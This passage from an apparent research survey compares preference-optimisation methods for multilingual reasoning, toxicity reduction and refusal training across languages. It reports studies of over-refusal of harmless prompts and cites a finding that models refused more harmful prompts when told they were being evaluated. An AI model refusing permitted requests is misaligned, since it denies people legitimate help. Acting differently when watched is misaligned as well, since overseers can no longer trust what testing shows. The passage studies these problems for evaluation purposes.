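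She and colleagues also tried PPO, with the translation model's score as the reward. On MSVAMP, PPO raised MathOctopus from 41.2 to 49.3 and MetaMathOctopus from 53.0 to 57.5, smaller gains than one round of DPO produced. On MGSM, MathOctopus gained 2.0 points in Bengali, 4.8 in Thai and 2.0 in Swahili with PPO, compared with 1.6, 4.4 and 1.2 with DPO. These results do not show which algorithm is better, because the PPO runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters and were still improving when they ended.

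The choice of problems mattered more. The preference pairs came from about 1,700 problems that the models had not seen in instruction tuning. When She and colleagues built pairs from the instruction-tuning problems instead, accuracy on MSVAMP was 31.6 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent with the new problems. They suggest that the model had memorised the solutions, so its samples were too alike to provide useful contrasts. This result is a reason to keep some problems out of instruction tuning and use them at the preference stage.

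The MAPO results also include rare measurements of a model before multilingual instruction tuning, after it, and after DPO. The model, MetaMathOctopus, began as MetaMath, which was tuned on English mathematics. Multilingual instruction tuning lowered its French score on MSVAMP from 62.0 to 57.2, and DPO then raised it to 68.6. Its German score on MGSM fell from 56.8 to 49.6, then rose to 53.6, although with 250 problems the standard error is about 3 points. DPO reversed a loss from earlier tuning here, but it trained directly on the ability that had declined.

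### Choosing a language to reason in

English is not always the best language for a model to reason in. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, had Qwen3-4B solve school problems by reasoning in English and in another language. On roughly 3 to 9 per cent of all the problems, depending on the language, the model reached the right answer in the other language but not in English.

One study trained models to pick the better language for each problem. A model reasoned about each question once in English and once in another language. The study selected the reasoning that led to the better answer and dropped questions on which the two did equally well. The main training was supervised and used only the selected reasoning. An additional DPO step used the same data, with the selected reasoning as the chosen reply and the other as the rejected one.

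The supervised step raised the average score of all three Qwen3 models on all four tests, two in mathematics and two on cultural knowledge. DPO then raised six of these 12 scores and lowered six. Eleven changed by 1.1 points or less. The other, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on translated competition problems, rose from 34.5 to 38.7 per cent, but that test has only 30 problems per language. Ye and colleagues' claim that DPO brings a second jump in mathematics rests mainly on this one score.

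The language a model reasons in may affect its answers to cultural questions. Asked what people should avoid during the Chinese Ghost Festival, Qwen3-32B reasoned in English and chose haircuts. The trained version reasoned in Chinese, recalled warnings about water, and correctly chose swimming. On Swahili mathematics problems, however, the 4-billion-parameter model gave its final answer in Swahili only 24.0 per cent of the time after training, down from 26.4 per cent before.

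Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, made the choice of language part of reinforcement learning. Their method, LRPO, samples several replies to each question, some in the question's own language and the rest in languages picked by a component called a router. The router keeps a running score for each language by topic and region, and favours languages that have earned high rewards. It still picks the others sometimes, so that an early bad result does not rule a language out.

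The reward for a reply is its similarity in meaning to a good reference answer, or zero if the reply is in the wrong language. Similarity scores are higher for some language pairs than for others, so Guo and colleagues first correct for this difference. They then use GRPO to train the model on these rewards.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | School mathematics (%) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
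| None | 24.9 | 28.6 |
| DPO | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| MAPO | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 32.3 | 30.4 |
| LRPO | 38.3 | 32.2 |

LRPO did best on this model, but on Llama 3.2 1B its average was almost the same as GRPO's (22.3 against 22.2). Qwen2.5-1.5B's gains were also almost entirely in the training languages. In other languages, it averaged 19.1 after LRPO and 19.4 after GRPO. MAPO's weak result does not contradict the earlier one, because She and colleagues started from models tuned for school mathematics and trained them only on that subject.

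### Correct, in the right language and finished

Accuracy alone can hide a failure to reason in the user's language. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, therefore used a joint measure:

$$J=C\wedge L\wedge T$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". C is true if the final answer is correct, L if at least half of the visible reasoning is in the requested language, and T if the model finishes without reaching the length limit or getting stuck in a loop. Testers have to check all three conditions on each reply, because if 8 out of 10 replies meet each condition, anywhere from 4 to 8 could meet all three.

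They tested Qwen3-4B as released, after further instruction tuning, and then after reinforcement learning. The released version had already been through extensive post-training. The test had 70 competition mathematics problems in each language, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table gives averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, in per cent.

| Stage | Correct | In requested language | Unfinished | All three conditions met | Problems with at least one such reply in 16 |
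|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 84.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, language also rewarded | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 60.0 | 81.7 |

The released model's results varied widely by language, so its figure of 39.8 per cent does not describe any single one. It reasoned in Chinese and Russian more than 99 per cent of the time when asked to, but it almost never reasoned in Spanish, French or Arabic when asked to. In a separate test in Swahili, it solved 54.3 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but never while reasoning in Swahili.

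### What instruction tuning fixed and broke

For the instruction tuning, Li and colleagues used 43,218 worked solutions, about 7,000 in each of the five languages and English. Another Qwen3 model had translated them from English. The tuning almost eliminated reasoning in the wrong language but lowered single-sample accuracy by 14.8 points. Scores on the joint measure rose greatly in Spanish, French and Arabic because they had started near zero. They fell by 16.5 points in Chinese and 7.9 in Russian because the model already reasoned in those languages and now made more mistakes.

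Mixing languages does not seem to have caused the loss of accuracy, since English accuracy fell by 8.8 points after the multilingual tuning and by 9.2 after tuning on English solutions alone. Errors in the training data do not seem to fully explain the loss either. About 18.5 per cent of the original solutions had a wrong final answer, but the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, whose data was filtered for correctness, also fell, from 78.1 to 66.0 per cent. Li and colleagues think the new solutions overwrote some of the models' earlier mathematical training.

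The tuning also caused loops. On a problem about pouring orange juice into four glasses, the tuned model repeated one Arabic sentence 442 times and reached the length limit without an answer. The loops appeared in all five languages but hardly ever in English.

The model tuned only on English looped more in Chinese and Russian, where it still reasoned in the language of the prompt, but barely more in Spanish, French and Arabic, where it reasoned in English. Looping therefore seems to depend on the language the model reasons in, and it does not require translated training data.

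### Three rewards for reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then trained the tuned model with PPO on 16,754 mathematics problems in the same six languages. They tried three rewards, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ℓ* runs from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reasoning is in the requested language:

$$R_{\mathrm{correct}}=c$$

$$R_{\mathrm{added}}=0.7c+0.3\ell$$

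$$R_{\mathrm{gated}}=c\,(0.7+0.3\ell)$$

For a French prompt, the rewards are:

| Reply | Correctness only | Language added | Language gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, in French | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula gives the same reward for reasoning in French and English, so it does not encourage the model to keep reasoning in French. After training with it, the model reasoned in the requested language 8.7 per cent of the time, down from 99.4 per cent.

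The second formula has a different fault, which is that it gives a model 0.3 for a wrong answer if the model writes in French. During training, between 44 and 82 per cent of all the reward went to wrong answers. After 200 steps, Li and colleagues therefore switched to the third formula, which rewards language only when the answer is correct. This two-phase run kept the rate of reasoning in the requested language at 99.8 per cent.

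The benefit of the switch is less certain than the need for a language reward. The model solved 83.4 per cent of the problems in the requested language at least once in 16 attempts before the switch, and 81.7 per cent after it. Since the final score did not improve, the case for the third formula rests on where the reward went during training. The phases also differed in batch size, length limit and number of steps.

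Both the correctness-only run and the two-phase run almost eliminated unfinished replies. Both also penalised very long replies, so the experiment does not show how much the correctness reward contributed. Neither run restored accuracy, which stayed near 60 per cent. The joint score barely moved, from 60.2 to 60.0, because most replies that would have looped now ended in a wrong answer. Wrong but finished replies in the requested language rose from 18 to 39 per cent. Ending the loops still saves computation, since a loop can use up 24,576 tokens, but a confident wrong answer may mislead a user more than no answer.

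The study holds the test and model family constant, but each run used only one random seed. None of the runs used DPO.

### Learning from the same English problems

Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, so they could not compare the two from the same starting point. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,000 English mathematics problems, once with instruction tuning and once with GRPO. The table shows results on 500 problems in each of 11 languages, of which Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are low-resource.

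| Training | English accuracy (%) | Average outside English (%) | Low-resource languages (%) | Replies in the wrong language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.80 | 48.52 | 27.40 | 0.18 |
| Instruction tuning | 76.80 | 48.20 | 22.13 | 4.40 |
| GRPO | 79.20 | 51.74 | 29.53 | 0.49 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy in English but lowered it in the low-resource languages. Scoring used only the final answer, so replying in the wrong language did not directly lower accuracy. With 1,500 low-resource questions, each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 5.3-point loss after instruction tuning is much clearer than the 2.1-point gain after GRPO.

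Both methods used the same starting model, training problems and test. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of checking answers, because GRPO sampled 16 of the model's own replies to each problem, while instruction tuning used written solutions. Format and language also each made up a tenth of the GRPO reward. DPO on the model's own replies would share some of these features, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

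They also found that training with GRPO on 1,000 English problems and their Russian translations gave a higher average accuracy (57.9 per cent) than training on 2,000 English problems (55.8 per cent). When not told which language to use, the model trained only on English replied in the wrong language 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model trained on both languages.

### The price of reasoning in the user's language

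Training a model to reason in the user's language may reduce accuracy even when the reward depends on a correct answer. In the experiments on puzzles, Dobler and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO on the same prompts. One gave extra reward for reasoning in English, and the other for reasoning in the language of the prompt. As in the gated formula, both gave the extra reward only when the answer was correct.

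In the languages used for training, rewarding English gave average scores 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in languages such as French and Chinese. When trained on Swahili prompts, the smallest Gemma model improved on easy mathematics if it reasoned in English, but fell below its starting score if it reasoned in Swahili.

The average gap may understate the disadvantage for languages in which the model is weak. Dobler and colleagues used the prompt-language reward only where at least 2.5 per cent of the model's initial reasoning was already in that language, because reinforcement learning cannot reward reasoning that the model never produces. Most of the post-trained Qwen3 models met this condition only in Chinese. For a language like Swahili, a team would first have to instruction-tune such a model on Swahili reasoning,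 which brings back the risk of loops and lost accuracy.

Li and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, accuracy was 60.5 per cent for the model that had gone back to reasoning in English and 60.1 per cent for the one that kept to the requested language. All five languages they studied have plenty of text available, and both models had first been tuned on thousands of solutions in each. After such tuning, a team working in similar languages can probably have a model reason in the user's language with little loss of accuracy.

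The puzzle experiments control for the algorithm and the number of training steps, and comparing their wide range of models shows how much the starting point matters. On easy mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 61.0 points in its training language and reached 77.9 per cent, while the post-trained Qwen3-4B gained only 1.0 point but reached 81.9 per cent. A large gain from reinforcement learning may therefore mean only that a base model has caught up with ordinary post-training.

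Performance also fell in particular languages even when the average improved. Post-trained Qwen3 models became much worse at unfamiliar puzzles containing English text after further training on Swahili or Telugu prompts, but they kept their ability in the training language.

### Applying the findings to preference pairs

The evidence for DPO is narrower than the evidence for reinforcement learning. MAPO shows that DPO can improve models' performance on school mathematics in many languages, using short solutions that the model writes itself. The experiments that found the return to English and the repair of loops used reinforcement learning on long reasoning, and none tested whether DPO has the same effects.

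The reward formulas still suggest how to build pairs. A team could sample several replies to each prompt, score them with one of the formulas and let the higher-scoring reply be the chosen one. For a French prompt, the formulas would give these choices:

| Replies compared | Correctness only | Language added | Language gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in French, correct in English | Tie, no pair | French | French |
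| Wrong in French, wrong in English | Tie, no pair | French | Tie, no pair |
| Wrong in French, correct in English | English | English | English |

The gated formula avoids choosing a wrong answer just for its language, but the last row is a problem under all three formulas. If a model is usually wrong in Swahili and right in English, many of its pairs will teach it to reason in English. A safer design would compare correct and wrong Swahili solutions, and add some pairs that contrast a correct Swahili solution with a correct English one.

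Loops may be harder to remove with DPO. If the rejected reply is a loop of 24,000 tokens, DPO can lower its log-probability by 5 by making each token only about 0.02 per cent less likely, which satisfies the loss but would hardly stop the loop. Cutting the rejected reply off soon after the repetition begins would concentrate the training signal where the model goes wrong. This reasoning is based on the form of the loss and has not been tested, so a team that shortens replies this way should measure unfinished replies separately from wrong ones in every language.

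## Refusals and toxic text across languages

Developers also use DPO to train models to avoid toxic text (such as insults, threats and obscenity) and to refuse harmful requests. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that English pairs alone greatly reduced toxic text in 17 languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, concluded that English pairs are not enough to make models refuse harmful requests in other European languages. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

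### Less toxic text from English pairs

Li and colleagues trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the chosen reply and a toxic one as the rejected reply. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored their toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the 17 languages.

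| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less. Li and colleagues trained every parameter of the two smallest models but less than 2 per cent of the parameters in the others, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result does not show that size makes transfer harder.

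All six models wrote less fluent text after DPO, as measured by another language model, and the Llama and Aya models also became more repetitive. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three general tests in four languages hardly changed. However, its score on one of the tests, a multilingual MMLU, was only about 28 per cent before DPO, barely better than guessing, so it had little room to fall.

### Shared features as an explanation

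To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the 196,608 neurons in mGPT's layers. Neurons are small units that respond to patterns in the text so far and make certain tokens more likely. Using English examples, they identified 36 neurons that contribute to toxic text. Several of these promote words with related meanings in many languages at once, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian.

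When Li and colleagues directly reduced the activity of these 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. English DPO also made the same neurons less active on prompts in every language. This is good evidence that, in mGPT, English training suppresses features that other languages share, although Li and colleagues did not repeat the neuron analysis on the larger models.

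If this explanation is right, transfer should be strongest to languages that the model represents in much the same way as English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which uses the model's internal vectors to match a sentence in another language to its English translation. Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity and so accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the correlation may partly reflect how well the model handles each language. A team can run the retrieval test before training, but it gives only a rough forecast.

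### Refusals in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request is paired with a refusal as the chosen reply and a harmful answer as the rejected reply. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that had their refusals removed, and ran DPO on four mixtures of languages. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests in each language.

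The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The lower-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Pairs | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 | 8B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 67.2 | 68.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
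| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Training the 70B model on English preference pairs removed most of its harmful answers, but the rate of harmful answers was still 19.8 per cent in Slovenian and 13.5 per cent in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages reduced these rates to 1.5 and 0.7 per cent. For the 8B model, training on English alone worked better than training on all 12 languages, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced 12-language mixture was best for both sizes.

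The balanced mixture also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the 70B results do not separate the benefit of more languages from the benefit of more data.

A second experiment with the 8B model avoids this problem by training on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, training on English pairs led to fewer harmful answers than training on pairs in the tested language. After training on Latvian alone, the model gave harmful answers to about 21 per cent of requests on average, compared with 2.5 per cent after training on English.

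### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model's low rates partly reflect replies in the wrong language. English-only DPO cut the share of Slovak requests the model answered in Slovak from 73.8 to 23.4 per cent. Across all 12 languages, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 91.4 to 68.8 per cent, and the balanced mixture lowered it about as much. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. A refusal in English prevents harm, but a user who reads only Slovak won't know why the model refused.

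Some released models have the same fault. Of the seven models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the fewest harmful answers, at about 1 per cent, but its refusals were nearly always in English.

Refusal training changed scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, by less than a point in every language, but written answers got worse. Krasnodębska and colleagues set 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text, and had a judge model rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply fulfilled the task. In the lower-resource languages, the 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only DPO and to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages. This may be because every chosen reply in the training data was a refusal, so no pair rewarded a useful answer.

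RefusEU contains only harmful requests, so it cannot detect over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. English preference pairs cut mGPT's toxicity rate from 46.8 to 3.9 and the 70B model's rate of harmful answers from 67.9 to 5.1, a reduction of about 92 per cent in each case. Li and colleagues treat their result as successful transfer, while Krasnodębska and colleagues stress the harmful answers that remain in languages such as Slovenian.

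The choice of languages probably explains most of the rest. Li and colleagues could test only languages that their toxicity classifier supports, all of which they describe as high- or mid-resource. English-only training also worked well for the 70B model in RefusEU's high-resource languages, where 1.2 per cent of answers were harmful.

The tasks also differ, because a model can avoid toxic text by making certain words less likely, whereas refusing requires it to recognise what the user wants. A polite request for help with fraud may contain no offensive words. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer for refusals. This may be because harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's internal representation of harm in English, as *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports from correlational evidence. *Who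 Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly finds that models start out safer in languages that share more internal pathways with high-resource languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their refusal-trained 8B models on RTP-LX, the toxic-text test that Li and colleagues had used. English-only training did best, with harmful output on 0.99 per cent of prompts, compared with 2.23 per cent after training on all 12 languages and 18.12 per cent before DPO. English refusal pairs can therefore reduce toxic text in other languages. But this does not show that the difference in tasks explains the disagreement, because the English-trained 8B model also did well on refusals. The experiment did not include the 70B model, for which English-only training had fallen short.

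The starting models may also matter. The Llama models had learned to refuse before their refusals were removed, so training on English pairs may have revived an existing ability. Most of the models Li and colleagues used had never been trained to refuse.

The two measures' results are also not directly comparable. If every continuation had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of being toxic, about 47 per cent of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. RefusEU's rates, by contrast, are based on one reply per request.

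### Languages further from English

The European results are weak evidence of how DPO affects safety in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, ran DPO on safety pairs in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it in ten languages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average failure rate on harmful requests fell from 21.2 to 8.4 per cent. Neither Javanese nor Swahili was in the training data. The rate fell from 39.4 to 6.7 per cent in Javanese but only from 69.5 to 53.3 per cent in Swahili, where it rose slightly on a second test. The same training lowered the model's average score on a multilingual version of MMLU from 48.2 to 41.5 per cent.

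Qwen3-8B's failure rate in Swahili, which includes both harmful and invalid replies, stayed at 94.9 per cent after DPO. Qin and colleagues also tried a method in which the model learns from its own safe reasoning in English. This lowered the rate to 63.8 per cent, with 57.1 points from invalid replies and 6.7 from harmful ones. A high failure rate in a language the model handles poorly may therefore mean that the model cannot write a proper refusal, and more refusal pairs may not fix that.

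One version of the same method cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate in Swahili to 4.1 per cent without lowering its MMLU score. This model's problem was different, because it could evidently identify the requests as harmful, but ordinary DPO in four other languages had not trained it to refuse them in Swahili.

Large gaps in refusal rates between languages are not unusual. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four open models refused 83 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts in English, but only 5 to 60 per cent in Somali.

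### Harms specific to a language or place

Translated English prompts miss harms that depend on local knowledge. To address this, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each language. The writers labelled about a third of the prompts as local, meaning that a reader needs cultural or historical knowledge to see the full harm. One example in Filipino is a request to explain why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, should not be educated.

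Aakanksha and colleagues trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages, on a mixture of 15 per cent safety data and 85 per cent general data. Further instruction tuning followed by DPO reduced harmful replies by 54.7 per cent, and the resulting model had a win rate of 71 per cent against the starting model on general prompts. With instruction tuning alone, harmful replies fell by 56.6 per cent and the win rate was 67.4 per cent. Adding DPO therefore made the model more helpful but did not further reduce harm.

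Most later studies also aim to reduce harm without losing helpfulness, but a win rate on general questions does not measure over-refusal, because such questions rarely look dangerous.

Harmful replies to French prompts fell by 32.1 per cent overall, but replies to French prompts about local harms became more harmful. Across the six languages combined, training on local harms alone worked best, even for global harms. After DPO on local harms alone, 8.0 per cent of replies to global prompts were harmful, compared with 12.2 per cent after DPO on global harms alone. Aakanksha and colleagues could not explain this result.

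In a sample of replies from the final model, human raters marked 30.5 per cent as harmful, while GPT-4, the automatic judge, marked 14.4 per cent. Both sets of ratings showed a large improvement over the starting model, but GPT-4's absolute rate is not reliable on its own.

### Refusing harmless requests

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows the percentage of such prompts that four released models refused on XSTest, one of three tests they used.

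| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Chinese | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| French | 13 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Vietnamese | 8 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Arabic | 11 | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| Korean | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Thai | 6 | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 6 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

With 100 prompts per language, each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. There is no general tendency to refuse more outside English.

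The gap in helpfulness was larger. Yoon and colleagues compared each model with a version that had its refusals removed, and asked a judge which reply was more useful. For Gemma 3, the judge preferred the version without refusals 19.3 points more often in other languages than in English. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and close to zero for Llama 3.3. Among replies of similar length, the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5 shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points. Safety training can therefore make answers less informative outside English even when the model does not refuse.

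Qwen3 showed the reverse, losing less helpfulness in other languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that engage less often in other languages. Their test with harmful prompts supports this only weakly, since Korean was the only language in which Qwen3's rate of unsafe replies was clearly higher than in English.

Evidence from African languages is sparser. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused nearly half of its harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and six African languages, though they gave more off-target replies in the African languages. Refusals were far rarer in *HealMed* (2026), which used ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu, and three other models almost never refused.

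DPO can also reduce over-refusal. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched wording in up to 60 languages. They further instruction-tuned four released models on refusals and helpful answers, then ran DPO on the models' own replies. The table shows percentages averaged over languages.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused: before | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Harmful prompts answered: before | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
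|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

DPO lowered over-refusal in all four models while harmful answers stayed rare. It reversed nearly all of the rise in over-refusal from instruction tuning in Llama, but only about a third in OLMo. Other losses from instruction tuning remained. Llama's GSM8K score had fallen from 84.0 to 67.9 and was still only 68.5 after DPO.

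The absolute rates of over-refusal may be overestimates. When Neuwinger and colleagues showed prompts in 11 languages to native or fluent speakers, the speakers agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the harmless ones. Some apparent over-refusals may therefore have been reasonable.

### Testing both kinds of error

A team needs harmful and harmless prompts in every language it serves, on matching topics. Translating part of the set from a common source makes languages comparable. Native speakers should write the rest, to cover local groups, slang and customs, and should check all the labels. A Swahili set could include:

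| Prompt | Source | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| *Ninawezaje kuua mbu ndani ya nyumba?* ("How can I kill mosquitoes in the house?") | Translation | Practical advice in Swahili |
| A request for help with poisoning a neighbour | Translation | A refusal in Swahili |
| A question about the customs of a local minority | Native speaker | An informative answer in Swahili |
| A request for insults about that minority in local slang | Native speaker | A refusal in Swahili |

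The team should sort replies into useful answers, harmful answers, refusals and unintelligible or off-target text, and record the language of each, because a single score would not show which problem needs fixing. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful Swahili prompts. It refuses 40 in Swahili and 30 in English, writes nonsense for 20, and gives harmful answers to 10. Its failure rate is 10 per cent if only harmful answers count, 30 per cent if nonsense counts too, and 60 per cent if a refusal must also be in Swahili.

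Test conditions can distort the results. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that non-English replies can look less harmful because the model is less competent or because a length limit cut them off. The limit should therefore leave room for scripts that need more tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused more harmful prompts when told they were being evaluated, in all 24 combinations of model and language, so test prompts should resemble ordinary use and keep the same wording before and after training.

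With 200 harmful prompts and a failure rate near 10 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Native speakers should read a sample of replies from each category, since an automatic judge may miss local harms.

If harmful answers are still common, the team can add pairs in the affected language that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. Pairs of two refusals are riskier. Razin and colleagues found that training on them can make a model refuse less often. If the model now refuses the question about mosquitoes, the team can add pairs in which the chosen reply gives the advice and the rejected reply refuses.

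## Judging replies: length, style and automatic judges

Preference optimisation often makes replies longer, and it makes a model's different replies to the same prompt more alike. The language models that usually judge open-ended replies tend to rate longer ones higher, so when a win rate rises, a team has to check whether the answers improved or only became longer.

### Longer replies

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this effect, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on English conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators had preferred slightly longer replies in both datasets. In the conversations, chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. But after DPO, the models wrote replies about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made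 them longer still.

The form of the loss contributes to this, because the same small change per token adds up to more in a longer reply. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. It also presents a modified loss that shortened replies by 10 to 40 per cent while improving performance.

Park and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract a small amount α from the reward for each token. With *a* and *b* again standing for the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities, the margin in the DPO loss becomes

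$$\beta(a-b)+\alpha\big(|y^+|-|y^-|\big)$$

where |y| is a reply's length in tokens. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen reply is 50 tokens longer. The pair then starts with a margin of 0.5, which lowers its initial weight in training from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen reply is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer reply won. With this term and a low β, replies were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a high β, but GPT-4 preferred them clearly more often.

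Evidence from other languages is less direct. In the experiments that used an English-trained model's implicit reward, replies grew by about a third despite a length penalty. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found that 23 open models averaged 2,337 characters per reply across 13 languages, compared with 585 for people answering the same prompts. They tested only finished models, so DPO may not be the cause of the longer replies.

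Formatting and directness can change in the same way. If most chosen replies have headings and bullet points, or give the answer in the first sentence, DPO teaches the model to do the same even if its answers are no more accurate.

### Less varied replies

Researchers measure diversity by sampling several replies to one prompt, turning each into a vector that represents its meaning, and calculating the average distance between the vectors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with 16 replies per prompt at each training stage of OLMo 3 7B, on 15 English tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

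| Version of OLMo 3 | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |

DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct version, which still had more of it before DPO. The training data probably matters too, since the Think version had learned from the reasoning of only two other models.

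The replies lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge still preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Win rates compare one reply with another, so they don't measure whether a model gives every user much the same story.

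Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a programming test, and 83 per cent remained on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a similar decline in variety in OLMo 2 7B after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The comparison used replies of matched length, so longer replies do not explain the decline. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, instruction tuning can either raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its training data. The same paper links the effect of preference optimisation partly to annotators, who tend to favour typical replies even among equally correct ones. Collecting more preferences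 of the same kind would not remove that bias.

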